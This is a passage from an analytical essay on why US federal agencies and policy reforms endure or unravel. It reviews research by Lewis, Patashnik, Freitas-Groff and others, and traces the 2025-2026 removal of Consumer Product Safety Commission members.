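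The largest multiple is the least reliable because it depends on so few terminations. For much of the period, presidents could close or merge agencies through reorganisation plans like the one that created the EPA, but Congress excluded some agencies from this power. Only one excluded agency founded after 1946, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, counts as terminated, and Lewis advises caution about the estimate.

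The evidence that fixed terms help agencies last longer is weak. The range includes 1, which would mean no effect, and the coefficient is significant only by the loosest standard Lewis uses. One likely reason is that Lewis counted terms that came without removal protection, a mistake his critics later found. Even secure terms expire, and other members may resign early. Lewis cites research by Susan Snyder and Barry Weingast showing that presidents needed about two years on average to win control of the National Labor Relations Board by appointing new members.

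Other things being equal, commissions lasted half as long as agencies with a single head. Official reviews had long criticised commissions as slow and inefficient, which may have made them easier targets. A commission with both fixed terms and a party-balance rule has an expected life about 2.5 times that of a single-headed agency with neither protection, if the three effects are multiplied together. A commission with fixed terms but no party-balance rule would last only about 0.8 times as long as that agency. Having several decision-makers therefore doesn't seem to protect an agency unless the law also limits whom the president may appoint.

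Fixed terms and party-balance rules also help to test Lewis's explanation, because neither makes an agency legally harder to abolish. Lewis reasons that if they lengthen an agency's life, it must be because Congress prefers the agency's policies. The party-balance result supports him, but only 23 agencies had such a rule. The opposition party might also defend a board because its own members hold some of the seats, which would produce the same result.

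Lewis could not compare these explanations directly because no measure of policy covered all the agencies. He assumed that insulated agencies stayed closer to the median member of Congress. His results therefore show which agencies lasted longer, but not how much of the difference came from their policies.

### Did the protection cause the longer life?

A group strong enough to obtain a statute and a protected board for an agency may also be strong enough to defend it for decades. The agency would then last longer even if its legal protections had no effect.

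Horn's theory suggests a similar problem. If regulation tends to produce both independent commissions and loyal supporters, a researcher might credit a commission's design for durability that comes from its task. Lewis therefore controlled for whether agencies regulated, decided cases or earned money from sales. He also controlled for divided government when each agency was created and, in other versions, for the size of the majority, how long it had held power and how many seats had changed hands at the last election. The main results held. But he had no measure of how strongly each agency's clients supported it, which he acknowledges would have been the ideal control.

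The estimate for budget review also makes the exemption look more protective than it is. Lewis counted an agency as exempt if it had ever received an exemption, because he couldn't always tell when the exemption began. Most exemptions were in the original statute, but some came later, and an agency had to survive long enough to receive one of those.

Insulation is supposed to protect agencies when opponents are in power, but Lewis's second model can't show whether it works best then. In that model, a new party in the White House raises the yearly risk of termination by 65 per cent, while the insulating features lower it. But the model applies the same proportional reduction for each feature every year, whoever governs, so a feature that helped only under friendly presidents could still look useful.

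In a related test, Lewis asked whether creation by statute mattered more under Republican presidents, who might want to shrink the government by closing the agencies that were easiest to close. He found no clear difference. But Republican presidents don't oppose every agency, and many of the agencies in the data began under Republicans. A closer test would compare protected and unprotected agencies before and after their founders lost power.

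### When is an agency most at risk?

The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1967 that agencies are most likely to be terminated when they are young, because they need time to gain supporters. Theories of insulation suggest instead that an agency is safest just after its creation, while its founders still govern, and becomes more vulnerable as the coalition breaks up. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, propose that the risk starts low, rises to a peak and then falls.

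Their explanation is that politicians learn about an agency mostly from its occasional visible failures. Closing an agency is expensive and nearly impossible to reverse, so politicians wait until they are confident it is bad. They notice and close the bad agencies, so the ones that remain are increasingly those that rarely fail.

Carpenter and Lewis examined 398 agencies, leaving out those meant to be temporary. The risk of termination was highest about five years after creation in the raw data, and between five and twelve years in the fitted models. Their abstract gives the peak as five years, and their conclusion as twelve. In a more flexible model, the peak is at either two or five years, and the difference between the first and fifth years is only just significant at the 10 per cent level. The later decline is clearer than the early rise, so the results don't fit a theory in which agencies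 become steadily more vulnerable.

Coalition turnover could produce the same peak, since founders often keep power for the first few years. Carpenter and Lewis included changes of party in their models and still found the pattern. They could not rule out another explanation, that agencies become more expensive to run in their early years.

They also found that agencies were less likely to end when the government had a large deficit, even though politicians usually present closures as a way to save money. Closing an agency brings immediate costs, such as severance pay, and most of its work normally continues elsewhere. In 1996 the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, told Congress that one official study of a plan to abolish her department had found savings of only $3.5 million, from eliminating her office and staff.

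In *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010) asked whether the value of insulation changes as an agency ages. They studied 63 federal bodies created during Franklin Roosevelt's first term, 16 of which still existed in 2007. Because all 63 began under the same president and party during the same economic crisis, the politics of their founding is less likely to explain why some outlasted others.

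Bodies created by law lasted an average of 36.9 years, compared with 22.8 for the others, but creation by law had no significant effect after adjusting for other differences. Independence from existing departments increased the risk of termination for about the first 5.5 years and reduced it afterwards. Boards and commissions showed the same pattern, with the change at about 6.5 years. This may be because a new body outside any department has nobody powerful to defend it, while an established one benefits from being left alone.

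The results for distance from the president are harder to interpret. On a five-point scale, greater distance was a disadvantage for about 4.4 years and then became an advantage. Reducing the scale to a yes-or-no measure of insulation reversed the pattern, with insulated agencies safer in the early years and at greater risk after about fourteen. Two measures of almost the same feature should not give opposite results, so neither is a safe guide to design.

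Boin and colleagues estimate twenty coefficients in their fullest model, but only 47 bodies ended, so a few unusual cases could easily move the turning points by several years. They nevertheless consider their conclusions robust because they have 1,854 yearly observations.

The New Deal also shows that an agency's founders can be more likely than their opponents to close it. A Democratic president and Congress closed 83 per cent of the bodies that ended, and more than half of all 63 were gone within twelve years, before Republicans had controlled either the presidency or Congress. Some had finished their work. The eight relief organisations, set up to deal with poverty and unemployment, lasted an average of 8.1 years. Democrats also held power for most of that time, so they had more opportunities to close agencies, but protection from Republicans would still not have saved most of these bodies.

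Boin and colleagues conclude that designers should give an agency enough flexibility to adapt. This advice is risky for a coalition that wants insurance, because a hostile president can use the same flexibility to redirect the agency.

### When an organisation ends but its work continues

All these studies track organisations, although a coalition usually cares more about the work they do. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it gave the remaining functions to a new Surface Transportation Board. Lewis counts such a change as a termination, and says that the government almost always reassigns a terminated agency's functions. The Bureau of Mines was unusual because most of its functions ended too.

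Some terminations are victories for an agency's supporters. The government closed four narcotics agencies when it created the Drug Enforcement Administration, which had a stronger mandate. Lewis counts these closures as four terminations, although people who wanted tougher enforcement gained. He defends this by arguing that each agency's original design was a compromise, so opponents of tougher enforcement lost the limits they had bargained for.

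The opposite error may matter more for the insurance argument. An agency that keeps its name and legal form counts as a survivor even if a new president has reversed its policies. Under Lewis's rules, the dismissal of three product safety commissioners in 2025 would not count as a termination. His data end in 1997 and the data on the New Deal bodies end in 2007, so neither study covers what happened to insulated agencies in the American reorganisations of 2025 and 2026.

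A literature review by Kuipers and co-authors finds that researchers define termination in different ways, which affects their results. It proposes dropping the language of life and death and studying "transitions" instead. Researchers could then record separately whether an agency lost its name, its staff or its functions, which would distinguish the Interstate Commerce Commission from the Bureau of Mines.

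## Why do some reforms survive after attention fades while others unravel?

Lewis had no measure of how strongly each agency's clients supported it. The political scientist Eric Patashnik thinks such support largely decides which reforms last. *Reforms at Risk* (Patashnik 2008) follows a set of American reforms for years after Congress passed them. Most are general-interest reforms, which bring small benefits to many people and take something valuable from a small, organised group. Much like the product safety commission of 1972, they face powerful opponents from the start and lack obvious defenders once passed.

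### Attention falls while the losers stay organised

Suppose a price rule is worth $8 million a year to each of 100 companies and costs each of 200 million customers $5 a year. If a reform ends the rule, customers gain $1 billion a year and the companies lose $800 million, so the country is better off. But each company has good reason to hire a lobbyist to win back its $8 million, while no customer will hire one to protect $5.

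Reforms like this tend to pass when the public is unusually interested. In 1972 Downs described a cycle in public attention, using ecology as his example. A problem exists for some time before most people notice it. They then become alarmed and enthusiastic, and expect a quick solution. As they gradually realise what real progress would require, interest declines until, in the last stage, few people think about the problem. Downs expected the organisations founded during the enthusiasm to outlive it, but the closure rates that Lewis later found suggest he was too optimistic.

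Peters and Hogwood's *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) checked the idea against the history of American federal organisations. Organisational activity on an issue peaked when public concern was highest or just afterwards. A typical new agency therefore starts work when interest is about to fall, and receives less public attention during its most vulnerable years.

Programmes are also at risk in those years. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, Patashnik cites a study of federal programmes by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell. In its first ten years, a programme had a 1 per cent chance of ending each year, and a 4 to 5 per cent chance of ending or changing substantially. If those rates held steady, about 90 per cent of programmes would still exist after a decade, but only 60 to 66 per cent would have survived without substantial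 change. Counting only closures would therefore miss most of the programmes that ended or changed substantially.

### Changing who has something to lose

In Patashnik's explanation, reforms last when they break up the alliance that ran the old policy and lead other people to invest in the new arrangement. Political scientists call this alliance a policy subsystem. It usually includes the companies that benefited from the old policy, the officials who administered it and the legislators who protected it. If a reform leaves the alliance intact, the reform's supporters have to win the same fight again every few years. A company that builds a plant or a network because of a reform will lose money if Congress reverses it, so the company will defend the reform even if it never wanted it.

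One explanation is policy feedback, the process by which a policy changes the interests, investments and alliances that later support or attack it. Insulation makes reversal harder for politicians who want it, while feedback reduces the number who want it, an effect that can grow with time. A policy that faces a 10 per cent risk of repeal every year has a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten years and a 12 per cent chance of lasting twenty. If growing investment instead cuts the risk by one percentage point a year until it reaches 1 per cent, those chances rise to 57 and 51 per cent, with nearly all the danger in the first decade.

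Patashnik classifies what happens after a reform by how much groups invest in it and whether their identities and political alliances stay stable. When groups invest extensively but otherwise stay the same, the result is entrenchment. When their identities and alliances change as well, the result is reconfiguration, meaning a different politics from before. When groups invest only modestly, the reform is likely to be reversed or eroded.

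A reform can erode without being repealed. In *How to sustain reforms*, Kelman highlights Patashnik's term "smothering" for cases in which the original reform remains formally in place while newer policies defeat its purpose.

### Six reforms compared

| Reform | Who lost | Who invested in the new arrangement | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline deregulation, 1978 | Established airlines and their regulator | New airlines, and carriers that built new route systems | It lasted, and the regulator closed |
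| Tax reform, 1986 | People and companies with special tax breaks | Hardly anyone | Congress restored many breaks |
| Medicare catastrophic coverage, 1988 | Better-off older people, who paid most of the cost | Hardly anyone before repeal | Congress repealed it after 16 months |
| Emissions trading for acid rain, 1990 | Power companies that burned high-sulphur coal | Power companies that planned around tradable permits | It outlasted the coalition that passed it |
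| Procurement reform, 1990s | Suppliers and lawyers who gained from the old rules | Purchasing officials and new technology suppliers | Simpler buying lasted, but the intended culture didn't |
| Farm subsidy reform, 1996 | Farmers who relied on price-linked subsidies | Few people outside farming | Large subsidies were back by 2002 |

Airline deregulation is the clearest case of reconfiguration. It ended the 1938 law's protection against new competitors, which Landes and Posner used to illustrate the commitment problem. An independent commission, the Civil Aeronautics Board, had administered and defended this protection. The 1978 Act set a date for the board to close, so the airlines lost the agency through which they might have recovered their privileges. Competition then damaged the old alliance more than Congress had. As Kelman recounts, it bankrupted the carriers that had gained most from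 regulation, while new airlines appeared and companies spent heavily on new route systems.

Congress deregulated only part of the airline industry. The Mercatus Center's *The Myth of “Deregulation” in Air Transportation* argues that powerful government interventions remain. The reform lasted in fares and routes, where it had abolished the old regulator and given companies a reason to invest.

The airline case also shows a limit to Patashnik's theory. Forty years of investment, loyal companies and a friendly agency gave the old system everything that is supposed to make a policy last, but Congress still ended it. Feedback can evidently protect a policy for decades without making it permanent.

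The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed special tax breaks that benefited a few taxpayers to pay for lower rates for many. By 2005 Congress had made more than 15,000 changes to the tax code, according to a presidential panel cited in Kamarck's *Reinventing Reform*, and many of them hindered or reversed parts of the Act. Airline deregulation had closed the airlines' board, but tax reform closed no equivalent body. The same committees wrote tax bills under the same rules, and the same lobbyists visited them. Patashnik observed in a lecture reported in Government Executive's *The Vulnerability of ‘Reform’* (2010) that the taxpayers who gained from lower rates never became a strong enough constituency to stop these changes.

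Mehrotra and Bayer use the word "unravelling" for the 1986 Act, but say they do not mean that Congress completely overturned it. The historian Joseph Thorndike thinks the 1981 tax cuts had a greater effect on the tax system than the 1986 Act because they changed the politics of taxation and the 1986 Act did not. Among other things, the 1981 law introduced indexing, which raises tax thresholds with inflation. Before that, inflation pushed people into higher tax brackets, so the government collected more without a vote. Afterwards, politicians who wanted that revenue had to vote openly for it.

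The 1996 farm law shows how much luck can matter. Congress passed it with support from both parties and replaced subsidies tied to crop prices with fixed payments. Farm prices then fell for reasons unrelated to the law. Farmers were still organised and still had allies on the agriculture committees, and Congress restored substantial subsidies in 2002. If prices had stayed high for ten years, farmers might have adapted to the new system. Patashnik calls the case mixed because farmers kept much of their new freedom to choose their crops.

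Procurement reform let officials buy ordinary goods with a credit card and eliminated most of the military's detailed specifications, including one for chocolate chip cookies that ran to twenty pages. It also abolished a special forum where losing bidders could challenge information technology contracts. New suppliers benefited, and career staff liked the changes. But the older interest groups survived, and members of Congress could still win more attention by exposing a scandal than by praising a sensible risk. Officials went back to avoiding trouble. Kelman says he can hardly disagree with a sentence of Patashnik's analysis, even though he ran the federal procurement office during these reforms and had every reason to call them a success.

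Emissions trading survived because it gave power companies a reason to keep it. Congress limited the total sulphur dioxide that power plants could emit and gave the companies permits that they could use, save or sell. The permits reduced the losses of companies that might otherwise have kept fighting the reform, and became valuable property that they would lose if the system ended. Patashnik argues that general-interest laws often need side payments of this kind to pass. Kamarck adds that side payments can help companies accept a reform once it is law, but that too many can overwhelm the reform.

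The trading system remained law after 2008, but it stopped influencing what power companies did. Court rulings and stricter rules on pollution crossing state borders had made its permits nearly useless. Permits that had once sold for more than $1,000 a ton were worth less than a dollar by 2012.

Six cases can't establish how often feedback works, and Patashnik chose them knowing how they had turned out. Once a reform is known to have lasted, it is easy to find investments that explain it. A stricter test would record who had invested what in the second or third year, predict which reforms would last, and check the predictions later. Patashnik and the political scientist Kent Weaver believe analysts could do some of this in advance. In *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability* (2020), they complain that analysts usually ask only whether a proposal can pass, and seldom whether it will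 strengthen or undermine its own support afterwards.

### Why the expected supporters often fail to appear

Reformers would like to copy Medicare. Lyndon Johnson signed it in 1965, believing that older Americans would defend their new benefits. The program was running within a year, and they did defend it. But Patashnik and Zelizer argue in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013) that scholars have paid too much attention to successes like this one.

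Many laws benefit people too little for anyone to defend them. The Model Cities programme of the 1960s was meant to test whether intensive spending could rescue about a dozen distressed cities. To win enough votes, its sponsors extended eligibility to 227 congressional districts without increasing total funding. Each district's share was then so small that no group cared much about keeping the programme, and the government merged it into another one a few years later.

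Other laws are vulnerable because their benefits arrive too late. Social Security began collecting payroll taxes in 1937 but was not due to pay monthly pensions until 1942. A rival programme of means-tested assistance paid people immediately and became more popular. In 1939 a Democratic Congress brought the first pensions forward to 1940, made them more generous and extended them to workers' surviving dependants, and in 1950 it raised benefits again. Social Security survived because its supporters kept enough power to repair it. This is a problem for the insurance argument, which assumes that the founders will soon be out of office.

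People who benefit from a reform also have to know that they benefit. The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988 passed by a wide margin and expanded cover for older people, who had to pay for it themselves. The richest would pay up to $800 a year extra. Opponents falsely claimed that everyone would pay the maximum, and support collapsed even among the poorer people who stood to gain most. Kamarck puts more weight on a real grievance, that wealthier people had to pay for cover they already had. *Sustaining Health Care Reform*, from the IBM Center for The Business of Government, stresses that the premiums came before the benefits. These explanations fit together, because a false rumour about costs spreads more easily when people are already paying but have not yet received any benefits.

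Even a reform with willing supporters may need a government agency that can act for them. Patashnik and Zelizer compare two agencies that fought racial discrimination around 1970. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission made progress in the labour market. The Department of Housing and Urban Development had backing from courts and campaigners, but it lacked the autonomy to withstand a backlash and failed to break up segregated housing. Independence mattered here as a complement to outside support.

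The vote that creates a law also affects how well it lasts, but the evidence is mixed. Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan found that laws passed under unified government were more likely to keep their original form, and that laws with more votes against them were more likely to be amended later. Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead, whom Patashnik cites in the Niskanen interview, found that a law backed by only one party was more likely to face repeal than one with equal numbers of votes from both. A coalition that governs alone can write a coherent law without many concessions, but the other party then has no reason to defend that law.

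### When a policy organises its enemies

A reform can mobilise opponents faster than supporters. Patashnik's later book, *Countermobilization* (2023), examines this kind of backlash, which he thinks has become more common in American politics. It tends to happen when a group, which may be an industry or a large part of the public, believes rightly or wrongly that it will lose something important.

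Barack Obama's health insurance law, the Affordable Care Act of 2010, provoked a campaign of this sort that lasted about a decade. Republicans fought the law in Congress, the courts and the states. Its drawbacks were easy to see early, when insurers cancelled some existing plans that did not meet the new rules, while several of the main benefits took three or four years to arrive. Scheffler (2024) blames part of the damage to the law on "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs", choices that helped it pass but made it easier to dismantle.

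The provisions that survived fit Patashnik's theory fairly closely. The expansion of Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, lasted. Millions of people had come to depend on it, as had hospitals, insurers and many state governors. Congress repealed the tax on expensive health plans, which economists had valued as a way to restrain costs but which had hardly any organised supporters. It also removed the penalty for going without insurance, which had been unpopular from the start.

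*Reforms at Risk* advises coalitions to break up the old alliance, but backlash makes this harder because the alliance's members will see the attempt as a threat. Airline deregulation worked partly because competition quickly ruined its opponents. A reform that only injures its opponents may give them a grievance and leave them with the money to pursue it. An agency that supervises an industry will usually face this problem, because it imposes costs on companies it does not intend to put out of business.

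Successful policy feedback also doesn't necessarily help the party that created it. Galvin and Thurston see little reason to think that popular policies will secure voters' loyalty to a party. Older Americans can defend Medicare and still vote for Republicans. This hardly matters to a coalition that only wants to protect its policy, but one that hoped the policy would also keep it in office may be disappointed.

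### Policies that last without supporters

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff offers a very different account of why policies last. He collected more than 800 state policies that were put to referendums in the United States since 1900 and decided within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. Because the votes were so close, measures that barely passed should be similar on average to measures that barely failed. If those that passed are much more likely to be in force decades later, the vote itself is probably the cause. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, addresses the main weakness in Lewis's comparison, which is that strong groups may be able both to get an agency protected and to keep it alive.

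Passing a measure raised its chance of being in force 20, 40 and 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80 per cent of the measures that had narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40 per cent of those that had narrowly failed. Many of the failed measures passed on a later attempt, mostly within the first few decades, and the gap stayed fairly steady after that.

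Patashnik's theory would suggest that the winners had built up supporters, but Freitas-Groff found no evidence that policies created their own support or that people changed their minds about them. The data better fitted a simpler explanation, that referendums happen when interest in an issue is unusually high. Afterwards interest falls to normal, and neither side bothers to reopen the question. Persistence was weaker for measures that received more news coverage beforehand or directly affected more people, as this explanation would predict.

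Fading attention therefore endangers reforms in Patashnik's account and protects them in Freitas-Groff's. Both can be right, depending on who stops paying attention. If everyone does, the policy stays as it is. If the public does but the losing companies don't, those companies can lobby Congress without public scrutiny, as they did after 1986. However, persistence in the referendum data hardly varied by subject, even though some subjects must have had more determined losers than others.

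The two also measure different things. Freitas-Groff counts a policy as in force if some version of it is still operating, so a law to which Congress had added many exceptions could count as a success. *Quest for durability*, a book on climate policy, sets a higher standard, requiring that a durable policy both endure and remain influential. The acid rain permits of 2012 would meet only the first requirement.

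Agencies probably benefit less from public indifference than referendum measures do. A ban or a constitutional rule stays in force if nobody does anything, whereas most agencies need new money every year and new leaders every few years. Opponents can therefore reopen the question during the annual budget process without starting a campaign. A regulator also keeps making new decisions, and each one may remind a company why it objected to the regulator.

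Agencies are also easier to bargain over. Freitas-Groff found signs that policies persist less when politicians can adjust them by degrees, as they can with taxes. In Congress, proposals that failed often passed later in a weaker form. An agency's budget and powers can also be adjusted by degrees. Agencies survived at a much lower rate than the policies Freitas-Groff studied, since half of the agencies in Lewis's data lasted no more than ten years. That comparison is rough, because many of those agencies were created by executive action and their work often continued elsewhere.

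One part of the study applies well here. The value of winning a vote depends on what would have happened after losing it, and about two in five of the measures that narrowly failed were in force a century later anyway. The tendency for the losing side to catch up is even stronger in local votes on land conservation, where municipalities that narrowly rejected a measure later passed about 0.28 more such measures than municipalities that had narrowly approved one. A coalition that accepts a badly weakened agency because it fears there will be no second chance may be conceding too much.

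### Legal barriers or outside support?

Moe and Patashnik both think organised groups matter more than public opinion, and both expect the losers to keep fighting after a law passes. Moe thinks the outcome of that fight depends mainly on the structure the winners choose at the beginning. Patashnik and Zelizer reply that this view is static because it treats the groups and their aims as fixed, when a policy may change both. They add that later decisions can cancel the advantages the founders wrote into the law.

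Medicare is strong evidence for Patashnik's argument. An ordinary department administers it, under officials whom the president can dismiss, yet no recent president has tried to abolish it. The Independent Payment Advisory Board, which the Affordable Care Act created, is the opposite case. Its proposals for limiting Medicare's costs would take effect automatically unless Congress intervened, and the act made the board especially hard to abolish. Few bodies have had stronger legal protection, but doctors and hospitals stood to lose money, and no group expected to gain enough to defend the board. No president ever appointed a member, and Congress abolished it in 2018.

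Britain's Climate Change Committee resembles the agencies in this literature more closely, because it has done its job for years. The Climate Change Act of 2008 set legally binding targets for cutting emissions and created the committee to advise on them. *The political sustainability of climate policy* (2013) applied Patashnik's framework to the Act and concluded that legal commitment did not guarantee political commitment. The Act had won over some businesses and led to some investment, but not enough of either to withstand conflict between the parties.

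For a decade this looked too gloomy. Then, in October 2025, the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act. Reform UK had already said it would scrap the net zero target. The two parties together had 48 per cent support in the polls, according to the University of Sussex's *The political sustainability of climate policy revisited* (2025). The paper argues that the consensus on climate change had been protecting the Act, although many believed that the Act maintained the consensus. Only a handful of MPs voted against it in 2008, but in a survey that July, a third of Conservative MPs were unconvinced that humans were changing the climate.

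The same article quotes the economist Adam Posen, who argues that support from civil society, "not any legal statute", protects a central bank when it makes an unpopular decision. That probably goes too far, because Lewis found that agencies created by statute tend to last longer. A legal barrier can also delay an attack long enough for supporters to organise.

Moe's winners may also weaken their agency in a way the insurance formula leaves out. An agency slowed by rigid procedures has little to show the people it is meant to help. The product safety commission, for example, issued few early standards, which gave consumers little reason to defend it. If insulation delays the benefits that would have led people to defend the agency, it raises the premium, *c*, and reduces *s*, the share of the loss that insulation prevents.

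Patashnik's advice to Democrats in 2021, when they were deciding which social programmes to make temporary, suggests how a coalition might combine the two kinds of protection. He thought they could risk an early expiry date for Medicare dental cover because older people would organise to keep it. He wanted programmes whose beneficiaries were scattered or had little political influence to be as permanent as possible and to last at least ten years, since they might take that long to gain a following. By the same reasoning, legal protection helps an agency most when its beneficiaries are slow to notice what it does for them, provided the protection doesn't also stop the agency from doing that work.

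## How are protected agencies undone?

Repealing a statute requires the agreement of both chambers of Congress and the president. Several other ways of disabling an American agency require fewer people to agree, and some require no vote.

| Route | Who has to agree | Protection it gets around |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal or merger by statute | Both chambers and the president, or two-thirds of both chambers without the president | Everything in the original law |
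| Withdrawal of funds | Formally the same people, but one determined chamber can often force a cut | Creation by statute, unless the agency has its own income |
| Appointments and dismissals | The president, plus the Senate for new permanent members | Fixed terms and party-balance rules |
| Court ruling | A majority of judges, once someone brings a case | Removal protection and any other clause the judges find unconstitutional |
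| Drift | Nobody, as long as one veto point blocks an update | A detailed mandate |

Suppose a president and 45 of the 100 senators dislike a regulator. They can't repeal its statute, because ending a filibuster in the Senate takes 60 votes. But 45 senators are more than enough to block a bill that would update the regulator's powers, and the president can leave its vacant seats empty without anyone's approval. These methods also attract less attention than a repeal bill, which would alert the agency's supporters and give them time to organise. An empty seat may go unnoticed for months.

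An agency's supporters can save its statute by blocking a repeal bill, but they have to win a vote every year to keep its funding. When Congress can't agree on a budget, it softens this requirement by passing continuing resolutions, which extend existing funding. The Consumer Product Safety Commission has depended on these since its 2024 appropriation of about $151 million, according to Mondaq's *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls, and Recent Enforcement Actions*.

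Going to court is uncertain, and opponents may wait decades for a suitable case and sympathetic judges. But if they win on constitutional grounds, the agency's supporters can't reverse the result by passing an ordinary law.

### Three agencies that Congress closed

The Civil Aeronautics Board was established by statute, its members had fixed terms and protection from removal, and it limited competition among airlines for forty years. Its end began in 1977, when President Jimmy Carter chose Alfred Kahn, an economist who favoured competition, as its chairman. The board began approving discount fares and new routes more freely, which gave airlines less reason to defend it. United, the largest domestic airline, supported deregulation, although most other carriers and the unions had opposed it. Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 by huge majorities, and the board closed at the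 start of 1985.

Some of the board's supporters had therefore changed their minds, and Congress outvoted the rest. Democrats controlled Congress and the presidency both in 1938, when they set up airline regulation, and in 1978, when they dismantled it, so ending it did not require a hostile party to win power.

By 1995 the Interstate Commerce Commission had lost most of its supporters because it had little left to offer them. It had regulated railways since 1887 and trucking since 1935. Trucking companies and their main union, the Teamsters, valued its limits on competition and fought to keep them in 1980. Congress loosened the limits anyway, and another law that year gave railways much more freedom to set prices. Some customers served by only one railway still needed somewhere to challenge its charges, which helps to explain why Congress gave the job of hearing those challenges to a new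 board when it abolished the commission.

Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, when the office still had committed supporters but too few to win the vote. Congress had created it in 1972 to study the technical side of policy questions. It cost roughly $20 million a year and was overseen by six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties. Republicans had promised to shrink government, starting with Congress's own budget, and a research office with few clients outside Congress was easy to cut. Some Republicans, including Representative Amo Houghton, tried to save it. Congress did not repeal the office's statute, so a later Congress could reopen it by funding it again.

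More veto points would probably not have saved the aviation board, since hardly anyone in Congress still wanted it. Its own source of income might have saved the research office. The office's balanced board gave both parties a say in what it studied, but that didn't protect it once a majority had decided to save the money spent on it.

### The Consumer Product Safety Commission after 2025

Those three endings are poor tests of removal protection because Congress itself wanted the agencies gone. The product safety commission is a better test. Its 1972 Act contained most of the protections on Moe's list, and Congress has never abolished the commission.

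Opponents had already weakened the commission by other means. A 1981 budget law repealed consumers' right to petition for a safety rule and enforce the petition in court, which was the Act's best tool against an inactive commission. The staff also shrank sharply during the Reagan administration after complaints from business. By 2007 the commission had about 400 full-time employees, less than half the number in 1980 (Claims Journal, 2007). Removal protection was in force throughout, but it could not stop Congress from changing the law or cutting the budget.

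In February 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies to send their proposed rules to the White House for review. The three Democrats on the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) nevertheless voted to publish a proposed standard for lithium-ion batteries in electric bikes and scooters, according to *The CPSC Under Presidential Control* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Covington. In May they also voted to keep the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, from entering the headquarters, where its representatives wanted to dismiss staff. They were fired later the same day, according to Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge* (2026). One of the three wrote in *Stripping Agency Independence Has Condemned Americans to Death*, published in The Regulatory Review, that using their independence "is what got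 us fired".

The notices, sent on May 8 and 9, gave no cause, according to the district court's opinion in *Boyle v. Trump*. The commissioners sued on May 21 and won reinstatement, but in July the Supreme Court suspended the order while the appeal continued. The majority said its earlier ruling on the National Labor Relations Board "squarely controlled" the case, Howe reported on SCOTUSblog.

The dismissals immediately affected policy. All five commissioners had supported the substance of the battery proposal, and the protected majority had been able to refuse an instruction to seek White House review. After the dismissals, the two remaining Republicans withdrew the proposal from public comment and sent it for that review. Covington reports that this delayed public comment for most of a year and produced no substantive changes.

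The Act's quorum rule then constrained the administration. The commission normally needs three members present to do business. Two are enough if only three are serving, or for six months if only two are serving. By June 2026 only the acting chairman, Peter Feldman, remained, and Covington thought it very doubtful that he could issue, amend or repeal a safety rule alone. The quorum rule therefore blocked new standards but also helped keep the old ones in force. The commission regained its quorum on September 8, when the second of two new members took office, according to CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026).

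By then the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) had left the dismissed commissioners little chance of returning. The trade commissioners lost their removal protection because they issue binding rules, decide cases in-house and sue on the government's behalf, all of which the Court classed as executive power. The majority accepted that some bodies Congress creates, such as those that only gather information to help it legislate, have no executive power. It left aside the Federal Reserve and specialised courts such as the Tax Court. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court also did not decide whether a president may directly dismiss lower-ranking officers appointed by an agency's head.

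An appeals court applied this reasoning to the product safety commissioners in September 2026. Bicycle Retailer and Industry News reports that the judge who had reinstated them closed the case on November 30.

The commission's existence has been easier to defend than its members' jobs. Trump's 2026 budget proposed moving its work to the Department of Health and Human Services, which would require a new law (Consumer Federation of America, 2025). Republicans controlled both chambers, but Covington saw no movement on the proposal in Congress by the following summer. The administration's 2027 budget repeated the proposal. It also requested 10 per cent less money and 14 per cent fewer staff than in 2025 (Consumer Federation of America, 2026).

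Feldman claims "record-setting results" for the surviving agency, while former staff say in Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* that they fear it is weaker than ever. Feldman is defending his own record, and some of the former staff may have lost their jobs in the cuts. They may also be judging different parts of the agency's work. Covington expects recalls and penalties to continue but few new rules, which could satisfy people who judge the commission by its enforcement but not those waiting for a battery standard.

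Covington also warns of a stalemate when different parties hold the presidency and the Senate. The president would dismiss the other party's commissioners, the Senate would reject replacements, and the commission would lose its quorum. This is more likely here than at the Federal Communications Commission, because some companies will defend a regulator they dislike if it issues something they need. Broadcasters need licences, so they will press politicians to keep their regulator working, whereas toy makers can sell toys without a licence.

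### Why presidents act first

In *Unilateral Action and Presidential Power*, Moe and Howell (1999) described the logic of such dismissals a quarter of a century before they happened. The Constitution gives the president "the executive power" without defining it, so presidents can claim whatever the text doesn't clearly deny them. They also run the government day to day, which lets them act before Congress or the courts can respond. If neither responds effectively, the president's action stands.

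A simple model shows how much this is worth. Suppose policy is at 40 on a scale from 0 to 100, the median member of Congress is at 50 and the president is at 90. A third of the members, just enough to sustain a veto, are at 65 or above. If only Congress can change policy, it will pass a law at 50, and the president will sign it because he or she prefers 50 to 40. A president who can act alone will move policy to 65. Most members would like to move it to 50, but the president can veto their bill and that third will sustain the veto.

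Going further would be a mistake. If the president moved policy to 80, even the member at 65 would prefer a bill at 51. Two-thirds of Congress could then override the veto, and the president would end up with barely more than an ordinary law would have provided. Moe and Howell therefore expect presidents to expand their power steadily but with some caution.

Trump's dismissal of dozens of protected officials in a short time may still fit the model, even though it doesn't look cautious. He had less reason than earlier presidents to fear a reversal because his party controlled Congress and the Supreme Court was sympathetic. Moe and Howell expected the courts to be reluctant to stop presidents. In 2026 the justices went further and confirmed a power that had been disputed, which future presidents of both parties will also have.

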